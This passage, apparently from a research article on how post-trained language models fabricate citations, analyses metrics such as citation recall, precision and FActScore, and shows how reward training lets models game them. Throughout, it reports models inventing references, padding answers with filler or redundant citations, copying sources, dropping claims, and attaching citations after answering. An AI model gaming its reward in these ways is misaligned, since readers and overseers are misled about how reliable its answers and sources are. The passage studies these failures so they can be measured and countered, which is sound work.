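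Part of the effect is arithmetic. If each citation has an independent chance q of being fabricated, an answer with k citations contains at least one fabrication with probability

1 − (1 − q)^k

If each citation independently has a probability q = 0.4 of being fabricated, an answer with one citation has a 40% chance of containing a fabrication, and an answer with two has a 64% chance. A request that leads a model to cite more will therefore produce more answers with fabrications, even if each citation is no more likely to be fabricated. In the fifteen-model analysis, the request multiplied the odds of fabrication by 6.75 times as much in post-trained models as in base models. Holding the number of citations constant reduced that factor to 2.28. This suggests that much of the effect comes from citing more, though 2.28 is not a reliable estimate of the remaining effect, because the request itself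 changes the number of citations.

### The effect of each stage of training

On obscure works, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% at the end of training. The table shows the overall rise by stage, pooled across all questions and prompts. The rows for citing answers and fabricating answers come from Naboulsi's data, and dividing the second by the first gives the approximate share of citing answers that contain a fabrication.

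| Family and measure | Base | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 13B: answers that cite | 5.3% | 54.9% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| OLMo 2 13B: answers that fabricate | 3.3% | 34.1% | 49.4% | 48.9% |
| OLMo 2 13B: share of citing answers | 62% | 62% | 64% | 63% |
| Tülu 3 8B: answers that cite | 21.3% | 61.5% | 79.8% | 80.3% |
| Tülu 3 8B: answers that fabricate | 9.4% | 35.6% | 51.1% | 52.8% |
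| Tülu 3 8B: share of citing answers | 44% | 57% | 63% | 65% |
| Tülu 3 70B: answers that cite | 18.7% | 66.6% | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Tülu 3 70B: answers that fabricate | 9.0% | 28.5% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| Tülu 3 70B: share of citing answers | 48% | 42% | 48% | 48% |

In OLMo 2 and the larger Tülu 3, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabrication before post-training as after it. Post-training mainly changed how often these models cited anything. In the smaller Tülu 3, the share of citing answers with a fabrication rose from 44% to 65%, but the average number of citations in those answers also rose, from about 1.2 to 1.8. The comparison is rough, since the few base answers with citations may come from unusual questions. But it suggests that these models were already poor at recalling references before post-training, and that the problem became visible when post-training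 got them to cite.

Naboulsi had predicted something more specific. If models fabricate because fabrication pays, the rise should be steepest on obscure works, where a suitable source exists but the model probably cannot recall it. In simplified form, the regression is

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·stage + c·obscure + d·(stage × obscure) + …

where p is the probability that an answer fabricates, and stage runs from 0 for a base model to 3 at the end of training. The prediction was that d would be positive. Each stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by about 2.4, but the additional factor for obscure works, e^d, was only 1.09, with a 95% interval from 0.98 to 1.21. The predicted concentration did not appear.

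This null result is weak evidence because it came from only twelve checkpoints. Naboulsi had planned for 23, which would have given a 97.5% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, while twelve gave only a 73% chance. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83%, and the additional factor was 0.93, with an interval from 0.86 to 1.01, which makes the predicted effect unlikely.

The reward explanation may not require this prediction. If a rater rewards references of any kind, a model could learn to supply them on every question, and a model with a poor memory would then fabricate them on easy and hard questions alike. The null result is evidence against a tendency specific to hard questions, but it doesn't rule out a general habit of citing.

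### How well the fabrication checker worked

All of these figures depend on deciding which of 40,840 citations exist. Naboulsi's checker first looked each one up in databases of papers and court decisions. Naboulsi labelled a sample of 50 by hand without seeing the checker's verdicts, and the lookup alone agreed with 46% of the labels. It could not distinguish works that do not exist from works that the databases do not cover. A judge model with web search then examined the citations that the lookup had not confirmed. This second step raised agreement to 96%, above the 90% that Naboulsi had required in advance.

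However, a checker that always answered "real" would have scored 88% on that sample, because 88% of the citations were real. The actual checker's score differed from that by four citations out of 50, which could be chance (p = 0.125). Naboulsi therefore labelled 150 citations from the main experiment, deliberately including more fabrications. On this harder test, the checker's weighted accuracy was 71.9%, against 54.6% for always answering "real", a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. The checker caught 78% of the fabrications, and 78% of the citations it called fabricated really were.

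Other checkers also look better on easy tests. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a benchmark on which GPT-5.2's score for spotting fake citations fell from 96% on generated examples to 33% on real-world ones. (The score is F1, which combines the share of fakes caught with the share of alarms that are correct.)

The harder test also exposed a fault in the registered scoring. The judge model had never reviewed citations that the lookup confirmed as real, and 8 of the 20 in the sample were fabricated. Naboulsi had the judge model review the 6,852 such citations that could change an answer's score, and it classed 26.8% of them as fabricated. Answers to the request for citations contained the most of these unreviewed citations and answers to the request for length the fewest, so the corrected scoring widened the gap between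 the two prompts from 12.6 to 28.4 points. Readers who distrust the correction can use the 12.6-point figure.

The judge model's verdicts also drifted during the run. After the first 16,500 citations it searched less, and the share it labeled fabricated rose from 36.9% to 49.1%. After its searching recovered, the share was 49.8%. The mix of citations had barely changed, so the judge model or its search tools probably caused the drift.

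Drift would distort the main comparisons only if it affected some prompts or stages of training more than others. Naboulsi found no sign that it differed between stages (p = 0.83), or between prompts when comparing periods of the run (p = 0.12). Naboulsi did find a difference between prompts in a test based on how much the judge model had searched, but only for the prompt that permits uncertainty. When the judge model repeated 500 of its decisions, it changed about one in six. This rate did not detectably differ between prompts, but with so few citations per prompt, the check could have missed a modest difference.

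The differences between prompts and between stages are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates. Naboulsi supplied all the human labels, so nobody knows whether a second person would agree with them. The judge model had no access to the case-law database, so it may have accepted real case names with the wrong reference attached. The checker tested only whether the cited works exist. The next section covers whether they support the claims beside them.

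### How far the evidence supports the reward explanation

Naboulsi also tested whether a crude reward would favour the models that fabricate. A small preference model received four surface features of each answer: the number of citations, how closely their format followed a standard, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. It had no information about whether the cited works existed. After training on Tülu 3 answers, it compared 3,600 pairs of OLMo 2 answers and chose the post-trained answer over the base one 86% of the time. Among the 904 pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52%, and 856 of those pairs were ties, so the preference model was almost entirely choosing the answer that cited more.

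That makes the reward explanation plausible, but no developer trained a language model with this preference model. Evaluators also differ. Public voters in Search Arena tended to choose answers with more citations, while none of the four judge models that Hou and colleagues tested significantly favoured answers for having more.

The timing only partly fits the reward explanation, because most of the rise came with supervised fine-tuning, which uses example answers and no reward. Compared with base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after supervised fine-tuning and 17 times as high after preference tuning. Preference tuning added 12 to 16 percentage points in each model family, so a reward may have contributed. The people who chose the example answers for supervised fine-tuning could also have preferred ones that looked well sourced, which would be proxy gaming but not reward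 hacking in the strict sense.

Instruction-following could explain the same results. A post-trained model asked for two citations will try to supply two, and if it can recall only one suitable work, it may invent the other. Even on questions about prominent works, the request raised the raw fabrication rate from 16.2% to 44.9%. The control for length separates the effect of asking for citations from that of asking for a longer answer, so it cannot show whether the model fabricates because it is following instructions or because it is pursuing reward. The Qwen base model's behavior also supports this explanation. Naboulsi does not know what caused that behavior, but if the model's training text contained many examples of instructions and answers, imitation alone may have been enough to produce it.

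Whether this counts as reward hacking also depends on the true reward. Post-trained models produced more real citations as well as more fabricated ones. In OLMo 2, the share of answers with citations and no fabrications rose from about 2% to 27%. If the true reward were the number of genuine references, it would have risen with the proxy. The true reward would have fallen only if invented references do enough harm to outweigh the genuine ones, as they may in a court filing. Naboulsi's answer to whether this is reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

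The study also does not show that models internally represent which references are false. Naboulsi trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of Tülu 3 8B to separate fabricated from real citations, and it scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements scored 0.434 on the same task, no better than chance. The activations evidently contain information that correlates with fabrication, but it may not be a representation of falsehood.

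Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, come closer to testing the reward itself. They trained Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and to argue for its choice. They then applied reinforcement learning with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, with the passage in front of them. They approved 9.4 percentage points more answers after the reinforcement learning, although correctness barely improved. On questions the model got wrong both before and after, evaluators accepted 70.2% of its answers, up from 46.7%.

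Wen and colleagues' model fabricated evidence even before reinforcement learning, but some of that evidence was nonsensical or irrelevant. After reinforcement learning, its fabrications were more convincing. In one case it supported a wrong answer with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator gave the statistics as a reason to agree. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

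The parallel with citations is incomplete because Wen and colleagues studied quotations and statistics, not references. They also report examples of fabrication without counting how often it occurred, and their model is small and several years old. If the same thing happens with references, reward may affect how believable invented references are more than how often a model invents them. A tool that checks only whether references exist would miss that change.

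A direct test would train two copies of the same model after supervised fine-tuning. One copy would be rewarded for including citations, without any check on them, and the other's reward would ignore citations. If fabrication rose only in the copy rewarded for citing, the reward would be the cause. Rewarding a copy for references that exist would not settle the question, because that could reduce fabrication whatever had caused it.

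## Checking whether a citation supports its claim

A real reference can still fail to support the sentence beside it. Five of the eight citations in the padded coffee answer cited real papers that do not address blood pressure, and a tool that only checked whether the papers existed would have passed all five. Finding these failures requires comparing the source with the claim. A score based on that comparison is harder to game than a citation count, but a model can still raise it by saying less, copying its sources, relying on weak sources, or attaching citations to an answer it has already formed.

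### How a support check works

A support check splits an answer into claims, pairs each claim with its citations, confirms that the sources exist and are readable, tests whether they support the claim, and combines the results into a score. Choices made at each step can change the score.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) treats every sentence as one claim because linguistics offers no clear definition of a claim. But a sentence can make several claims, and it fails the check if its sources support only some of them. Smaller units avoid this problem but can lose their context. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which two citations follow the single word "novel", so it is unclear what the sources should show.

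An evaluator must also decide which claims need a source. Liu and colleagues required one for every statement about the outside world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic". They exempted little besides questions to the user and the system's statements about itself. A looser rule would exempt more uncited claims and so raise the score.

It can also be unclear which claims a citation is meant to support, because a citation after two statements may apply to both or only to the last. In their audit, Liu and colleagues counted each citation only for the sentence that contained it. An answer with one citation at the end of each paragraph would therefore score badly even if each source supported its whole paragraph.

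A source that exists may still be behind a paywall, or may have changed since the model read it, and the checker must then either count the citation as a failure or leave it out. Long sources are also harder to check. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, an automatic benchmark in which models cite 100-word passages, partly because people can verify those more easily than whole web pages. Several passages together can still be too long for the model judging whether they support the claim to read at once. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes an ALCE example where this happened, so the judging model may have missed some of the evidence.

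Liu and colleagues asked annotators whether a reader would accept the claim if it began "According to the cited pages". Pairs of annotators agreed more than 82% of the time. ALCE instead checks support with a natural language inference model, which is trained to decide whether one text implies another. The model agreed with human labels on full support for 85.1% of statements, and on whether a citation was useful for 77.6% of citations.

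The final average usually gives every claim the same weight, so an unsupported drug dose lowers the score no more than an unsupported aside. The average also covers only the questions a system answers. NeevaAI, one of the four search engines that Liu and colleagues audited, declined to answer 22.7% of the queries, while each of the others declined fewer than 0.5%. A system could raise its average by declining hard questions, although in this audit the engines that declined more often did not score better.

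### Citation recall and citation precision

Liu and colleagues defined the two measures that most later work uses:

citation recall = claims that their cited sources fully support / claims that need a source

citation precision = citations that help support their claim / all citations

A citation that fully supports its claim always counts as helping. A citation that supports only part of the claim counts if the claim's sources together support all of it and none does so alone. Suppose the coffee answer put both of its points into one sentence, citing the trial for the short-term rise and the review for daily drinkers. Each source would support half the sentence, so both would count.

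The measures work as a pair. An answer that cited every page on the internet after every sentence would have high recall, but its precision would be very low. To combine them, Liu and colleagues use the harmonic mean, known as F1, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ALCE automates both measures. Write φ(sources, s) = 1 if the inference model finds that the sources imply statement s, and 0 if not. A statement counts towards recall if it has at least one citation and φ(all its cited passages together, s) = 1. If it fails, all its citations get a precision of zero. If it passes, ALCE classes a citation c as irrelevant when both of these hold:

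φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other cited passages, s) = 1

A citation fails this test when its passage does not support the statement alone and the other citations are enough without it. The test allows redundant citations. If five papers each prove the same sentence, all five pass, because φ(c, s) = 1 for each of them. Gao, Yen and colleagues allowed this deliberately, since human writers often cite several sources for an important claim. A model can therefore pad an answer with redundant supporting citations without losing precision.

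The test can mark a citation as irrelevant even when it supports part of a sentence. Suppose the combined coffee sentence cites two trials of the short-term rise and one review of daily drinkers. Neither trial supports the whole sentence, and if either is removed, the other still supports the claim about the short-term rise, so ALCE marks both as irrelevant. Yet without both trials, the sentence would no longer be fully supported. Human raters following the rule of Liu and colleagues would accept all three sources.

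*ALiiCE* describes a related case where one citation supports a whole sentence and another supports only one of its claims. ALCE classifies the narrower citation as redundant, and the human rule would also reject it, even though it is reasonable. Judging each claim in the sentence separately avoids the problem. Human annotators accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE flagged as irrelevant, so these errors are frequent enough to matter.

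Suppose an answer makes ten claims that all need a source. Its sources fully support six of them, and seven of its 14 citations help support a claim. The other four claims carry five of the seven useless citations. The table shows how the two measures change if the model tries to game them by adding six irrelevant citations, or by deleting those four claims.

| Version of the answer | Claims | Citations | Recall | Precision | F1 |
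|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Six irrelevant citations added | 10 | 20 | 60% | 35% | 44% |
| Four unsupported claims deleted | 6 | 9 | 100% | 78% | 88% |

A citation count would rank the padded version first. Its recall would match the original's, and only its precision would be lower. Deleting claims improves both recall and precision, but leaves the answer with six points instead of ten. The reader benefits if the deleted claims were false, but loses accurate information if they were true and the model had simply failed to find a source. Neither measure distinguishes between these cases.

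### Choosing and training models on support

Even mild selection on a support measure can make the measure overstate the real gain. Gao, Yen and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. People then judged answers to 100 sampled questions from each of two datasets. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, automatic recall rose by 8.6 percentage points but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. On ELI5, a set of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9.

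This looks like regressional Goodhart, since choosing the highest-scoring answer also favours answers that the inference model mistakenly scored too high. The samples are small, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Most of the improvement on ELI5 was real, but only in support. Across the full datasets, the selected answers were no more correct than the ordinary ones (40.2% against 40.4% on ASQA, and 11.4% against 12.0% on ELI5).

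Reinforcement learning applies much more pressure. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, trained a research agent with 8 billion parameters using a citation reward adapted from *DR Tulu*. The total reward was

R = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searching

The rubric is a list of weighted criteria for the report's content, which a judge model marks one by one. The citation part gives 60% of its weight to support and 40% to presentation. For support, the judge model marks each claim as follows:

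| Type of claim | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support, 0 for none | 1 if the cited text is relevant, 0 if not |
| Uncited, needs a source | 0 | 1 |
| Uncited, needs no source | 1 | 1 |

Each claim's score is the F1 of its precision and recall, and the support score is the average over all claims. Zhu and colleagues give every uncited claim a precision of 1 because it introduces no irrelevant citation. An unsourced fact still scores 0, because its recall is 0 and its F1 is 2 × 1 × 0 / (1 + 0).

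The rule is more generous to sentences that say nothing checkable. A transition or summary that the judge model thinks needs no source scores a full 1, while a claim with partial support scores 0.67. In the ten-claim example, if the sources for the four failing claims give them no support at all, the average is 0.6. Adding ten linking sentences would raise it to 16/20, or 0.8, without a single new source. Under the definition of Liu and colleagues, recall would stay at 60% if annotators left those sentences out of the count. (The calculation assumes that the scoring program treats each uncited sentence as a separate claim, as the instructions to the judge model suggest.)

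A report made up entirely of such sentences would have a support score of 1. If the presentation score is 0 when there are no citations, its citation reward would be 0.6. A report with perfect presentation would score lower only if its support score fell below one third, since 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 = 0.6. The rest of the reward also discourages empty reports, because the rubric has the largest weight and more than half its criteria require specific facts. A model is therefore more likely to game the reward by writing a useful report with a lot of connecting text.

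The presentation score is

presentation = Q × (0.7 + 0.1d + 0.2n)

Q is high if the cited identifiers match text that the agent retrieved and the cited claims are not trivially short. This guards against invented sources and against tagging single words. The other two terms reward appearance. The term d is highest when citations are spread evenly through the report, and n rises with the number of different sources, up to six. Going from two sources to six would alone add about 0.01 to the total reward. That is small, but training compares eight reports on the same question, so it could determine how otherwise equal reports rank.

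Adding sources may also carry little risk, because each claim gets a single precision mark no matter how many citations it has. In the worked example, six useless citations cut precision from 50% to 35%. Here they might carry no penalty if they appeared beside useful ones, and they could raise the reward in a report with fewer than six sources.

On SQAv2, a benchmark of scientific questions, the agent's citation precision rose from 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning to 91.5% at the end of reinforcement learning, and its citation recall rose from 61.4% to 72.2%. The reward includes measures similar to both, so these gains are weak evidence of better research. But the score for covering the required content also rose, from 78.4% to 86.4%, so the agent did not improve its citations simply by saying less.

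### Safe claims and copied text

A model can keep its support score high by citing only what is easy to support. Wallat and colleagues describe a question about how long Gabby, a character in *The Choice*, was in a coma. The answer has two citations after the word "novel" and three after the title, but none after "three months", the only thing the user wanted to know. A checker that treats each cited phrase as a claim and averages over the citations would reward the answer for five citations that only repeat information from the question.

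Copying is an even safer strategy, because a passage almost always supports a sentence taken from it. Gao, Yen and colleagues tested two ways of cheating on ASQA. One answered with the top search result, word for word, and cited it. The other used only the first two sentences of that result. The table compares both with ordinary ChatGPT answers. The fluency score (MAUVE) compares the text with human writing, and coverage is the share of expected short answers that appear in the text.

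| Answer | Citation recall | Fluency | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.6% | 66.6 | 40.4% |
| Whole top passage | 99.4% | 20.8 | 35.1% |
| First two sentences | 98.7% | 67.2 | 18.9% |

Gao, Yen and colleagues conclude that ALCE resists such shortcuts because it scores fluency and correctness as well as citations. But each shortcut clearly failed only one of the two other tests. The whole-passage answer covered nearly as many expected answers as ChatGPT, and scored low on fluency because it was unnaturally long. The two-sentence answer was as fluent as ChatGPT's but incomplete. A model that copied a few well-chosen sentences from several passages might do well on all three measures.

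Commercial products have shown a similar pattern without anyone setting out to cheat. In the audit by Liu and colleagues, Bing Chat had the highest citation precision and stayed closest to the wording of its sources. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution and cited them accurately, although they were about the wrong subject.

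Across the four search engines, precision had a correlation of −0.96 with annotators' usefulness ratings. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the correlation appears to rest on just four points (the four systems' averages reproduce it) and the usefulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5. Copying is a plausible explanation for the correlation, but the systems differed in many other ways.

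Scoring the content separately is one countermeasure, as both ALCE and DeepRubric do. *DR Tulu* adds rules against copying during training. At each step, a language model compares several reports on the same question and writes new criteria, including negative ones for undesirable habits. The paper's own example of such a habit is copying retrieved text word for word to maximise citation precision. A judge model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the report's score is

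score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

A negative criterion can have a negative weight. If a report fully meets four criteria with a weight of 1 but also breaks a rule against copying with a weight of −1, its score falls from 1 to 3/4.

This method can respond to habits that nobody predicted, but only if the reports differ in those habits. To save computation, the training process keeps the evolving criteria on which the reports' marks differ most and removes any on which they all get the same mark. If every report copied its sources to the same degree, the process would remove the rule against copying.

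DeepRubric's instructions to its judge model may encourage copying, because they describe full support as the statement and the source text being "almost identical". They also require the source to cover only most of the information in the statement, so a statement with one wrong detail could still get full marks.

### Weak sources

A support check does not test whether the source is right, so an answer that faithfully repeats a false page can score perfectly. Liu and colleagues stress that their audit measured whether readers could verify statements, not whether the statements were true. Citing a blog post that states a conclusion bluntly may even score better than citing a careful review, because the judge model can match the post to the claim more easily.

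One countermeasure is to limit what the model can cite. Zhu and colleagues let their agent search only Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers during reinforcement learning. This rules out most weak pages, but also good sources on topics that the collections cover poorly, such as law or very recent events. They then evaluated the agent on the live web, where it could not have learned from a support score alone which pages to avoid.

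Another approach is to check the answer against evidence that the model being tested did not choose. Zhu and colleagues have a language model divide a topic into smaller and smaller questions, retrieve documents for each one, and use those documents to write both the research question and the marking criteria. The factual criteria come with their own supporting documents, so the judge model does not have to rely on whatever the report cites.

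To test these rubrics, the team took 750 reports and changed three to five facts in each, such as names, dates or negations. A judge model using the rubrics scored the original higher than the altered copy in 93.9% of pairs, compared with 86.8% when it used rubrics that a model had written after searching on the question alone. The test shows that independent evidence helps a judge model notice wrong facts, though the judge still missed 46 of the 750 altered reports. The test did not check whether the reports' own sources were reliable.

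A stricter test is whether the model finds the source that an expert would cite. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid the citation in passages from computer science papers and asked models to find the original by searching an index of papers. They treat this as separate from checking support, because several papers may support a sentence when the author meant to credit only one. Qwen3-4B found the right paper for 49.4% of 299 passages, and for 59.8% after reinforcement learning with a reward only for finding it. Gemma 4 31B did best, at 72.0%.

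Rewarding a model for citing the same paper as an expert would give it less to gain from citing whatever page agrees with its claim. But a different paper may be just as good, and the expert may have cited out of habit. Target matching is therefore another proxy, and Choi and colleagues describe it as one.

### Citations attached after the answer

Some systems write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. Gao, Yen and colleagues tested a simple version in which ChatGPT answered from memory and a program then attached the closest passage to each statement. On ASQA, the answers were almost as correct as those written with passages available (38.3% against 40.4%), but citation recall fell from 73.6% to 26.7%. The answers were often right but resembled none of the retrieved passages. A support check catches most citations added this way.

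Checking whether a source supports a claim cannot reveal that the model added a correct citation after it had already produced the claim. Wallat and colleagues therefore distinguish correctness from faithfulness. A citation is faithful only if the source was among the documents the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal influence on it. A model may state that Berlin is the capital of Germany because it learned this in training, and then cite a page that agrees, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalisation. The result looks exactly like a faithful citation, so detecting it requires evidence about how the model produced the answer.

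The team tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to give cited answers, on questions from Google users. They took a short cited phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. They then asked the question again with the altered document among the sources. The phrase without context is not evidence for the answer, so a citation to that document would suggest that the model was matching words.

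When the altered document was chosen at random, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57% for documents the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had already cited for something else.

Wallat and colleagues write that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which goes beyond what they measured. The figure is how often the model cited a document they had altered, not how many of its ordinary citations it added afterwards. A relevant document might also have contained other text that supported the phrase. If the model had only been matching words, it should have cited the altered random documents about as often as the altered relevant ones.

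The team tested only one model, in a compressed form. The procedure may also have encouraged late citations, because the model first answered without citations and then wrote a version with them. The experiment gives good reason to think that post-rationalisation occurs, but it can't show how common it is in other systems.

How a model came to cite a source may not matter to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there. It matters more when there is evidence the reader does not see. If a model answers the coffee question from memory and then cites only studies that agree with its answer, every citation can pass a support check even if a retrieved trial found the opposite. It also matters to anyone who takes a citation as a sign that the model consulted the source. That assumption is a particular risk in law and medicine, where sources are hard to read.

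Measures of support can encourage post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model answering from memory should cite itself or leave the citation out. But citation recall counts an uncited fact as a failure, and DeepRubric's reward gives it zero. A model that already knows the answer therefore scores higher if it finds a page that agrees with it than if it is open about where the answer came from. A separate label for statements from memory, with partial credit, would weaken that incentive, but it would also give models an easy way to avoid searching.

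Wallat and colleagues propose two tests of faithfulness. If someone changes the relevant fact in a cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on something else, such as another source or its memory. If someone adds irrelevant documents, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does. Passing these tests does not prove that a citation is faithful, and the results can be hard to interpret. A model that already knew a fact it read in a document might keep its answer after the document changed, and an observer could not easily tell whether it had originally used the document or its memory. Adding a document could also change how the model processes the others.

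Citations that a separate search adds to a finished answer cannot be faithful, because they had no influence on the answer. Faithful citations are possible, though not guaranteed, when the model cites as it writes.

### Support rates in search assistants and research agents

The audit by Liu and colleagues is still a useful reference point because 34 trained annotators, rather than models, judged whether the citations supported the answers. Between late February and late March 2023, the team put 1,450 queries to each of four search engines. The queries included past Google searches, new Reddit questions and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied.

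Recall and precision varied widely between products. Perplexity had a recall of 68.7% and a precision of 72.7%, and NeevaAI was close behind at 67.6% and 72.0%. Bing Chat had a lower recall, 58.7%, but the highest precision, 89.5%. YouChat's recall was only 11.1% and its precision 63.6%, yet annotators rated its answers the most useful. Recall also varied by type of question, averaging 44.3% on the essay questions, which no single web page could answer, and 63.4% on Google queries with a short factual answer.

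More recent figures come from automatic benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues report citation scores on SQAv2, which asks systems to summarise current scientific literature.

| System | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 ScholarQA | 81.2% | 92.4% |
| DR Tulu-8B | 73.7% | 88.6% |
| DeepRubric-8B | 72.2% | 91.5% |
| GPT-5 with search | 45.6% | 67.8% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 43.1% | 77.4% |
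| Perplexity Deep Research | 37.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with search | 29.4% | 68.5% |

None of the four general commercial products had a recall above 50%. This does not show that commercial products have become worse since 2023, because the questions, answer lengths and judging methods all differ. OpenAI and Google have also released newer models since these tests. Part of the gap between the commercial products and the rest may come from the form of the citations because, according to *DR Tulu*, commercial systems typically link to a whole page, while DR Tulu-8B cites the specific passage, which is easier to check. If citation form does contribute to the gap, the scores partly measure how easy support is to verify, which is useful to readers but differs from how often support exists.

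Training on a citation reward may explain some of the lead of DR Tulu-8B and DeepRubric-8B, but it isn't necessary for a high score. The top system, Ai2 ScholarQA, is a fixed sequence of steps built around a Claude Sonnet model, and Zhu and colleagues do not list it among the systems trained with such a reward. More training also didn't always improve citations. Between 1,000 and 1,900 steps, DR Tulu-8B's citation recall fell from 76.1% to 73.7% and its precision from 90.6% to 88.6%, while its score for covering the required content rose from 84.8% to 89.6%.

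The weight a benchmark gives to citations can decide which system wins. For most systems in the comparison, the overall SQAv2 score equals the average of the two citation scores and two content scores. Tongyi DeepResearch, an open system that gives no citations, gets 46.5 overall, although its content scores are 89.5 and 96.4. DR Tulu-8B beats GPT-5 with search by 86.8 to 74.8, though their content scores average 92.5 and 93.1. On DeepResearch Bench, where the main score depends on the quality of the report, GPT-5 with search beats DR Tulu-8B by 50.7 to 43.4.

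## Factual precision scores and the claims that inflate them

A support check depends on the sources an answer cites, so an answer without citations gets no credit, and a model can choose sources that agree with its claims. Factual precision scores avoid both problems because the evaluator chooses the evidence, such as Wikipedia or a web search, and measures what share of the answer's claims that evidence supports. A model can still raise that share without becoming more reliable. It can say very little, repeat itself, or add filler claims, which are true but do not address the question.

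### How a long answer becomes a score

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, asked language models for biographies and split each one into claims, which they call "atomic facts", because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. If the evidence supports S of an answer's T claims, its precision is

P = S / T

A model's FActScore is its average precision over the questions it answers. Human annotators who checked answers against Wikipedia gave InstructGPT 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and Perplexity, which searches the web, 71.5%. Perplexity included citations in 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones, so a citation did not indicate that a sentence was supported.

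The score gives every claim the same weight. It also assumes that the evidence settles each claim and never contradicts itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, makes the same assumptions. Neither version penalises omissions. Min and colleagues give the example of a biography of Mary I of England that is highly accurate but never explains how she became queen.

Precision also does not measure how much an answer contains. Two small models from 2023, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca made 17 claims per biography, of which about 7 were true, and Vicuna made 46, of which about 18 were true. Shorter answers have an advantage, because all three systems the annotators assessed made more errors towards the end of a biography. Since the score also leaves out questions a model declines, Min and colleagues recommend reporting it with the abstention rate and the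 average number of claims.

Human annotation cost $4 per biography, so the team also built an automatic version, in which one language model splits the text into claims and another checks each claim against passages from Wikipedia. The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human score. But the automatic version has no label for irrelevant facts, as the human version did, so a true but irrelevant fact can count as a success. The published totals show that irrelevant facts counted against the human score. They made up 14.8% of the total for Perplexity, which often copied search results that had little to do with the person. If the team had left them out of the calculation, Perplexity would have scored about 85%.

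Two later scores, SAFE and VeriScore, check claims against web search results, so they can cover topics other than biographies. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, rewrites vague references such as "he" and tries to remove irrelevant claims before checking the rest. Song and colleagues object that this step also removes many claims worth checking, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026). Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could verify and reads each sentence in context, but it credits supported claims even if they are irrelevant.

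To discourage very short answers, evaluators often combine precision with a measure of recall. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain, so they set a target number of supported claims, K, usually the median number of claims in the answers under comparison:

R = min(1, S / K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of P and R, like the F1 for citations.

This recall depends on how many claims are supported, while citation recall depends on which claims have sources. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that VeriScore's original recall could exceed 1, which the cap in this version prevents. They consider K partly arbitrary and report S directly.

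Suppose K is 20 and the evidence supports 12 of an answer's 28 claims. The table shows how the score changes if the model pads the answer, removes every unsupported claim, or cuts the answer to one true claim.

| Version of the answer | S | T | Precision | Recall | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 28 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Twelve true filler claims added | 24 | 40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
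| All 16 unsupported claims removed | 12 | 12 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| One true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

F1@K penalises the single claim heavily, but it gives the padded answer, which has all 16 unsupported claims, the same score as the corrected one. When S is no greater than K, F1@K equals 2S / (T + K), so every extra true claim raises the score. Once S exceeds K, recall stays at 1, but extra true claims still raise precision if the answer contains any errors.

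### Repetition, trivial claims and empty phrases

*Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation* (Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case of such gaming. The team trained a small model to explain its answers, with a reward from a larger model that judged whether each explanation was factually correct. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the small model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat" twice. When the team also rewarded varied wording, the model began to leave explanations unfinished. Asked whether someone on Venus would be unlikely to get hypothermia, it defined hypothermia and stopped. The paper gives examples of this behaviour but no counts.

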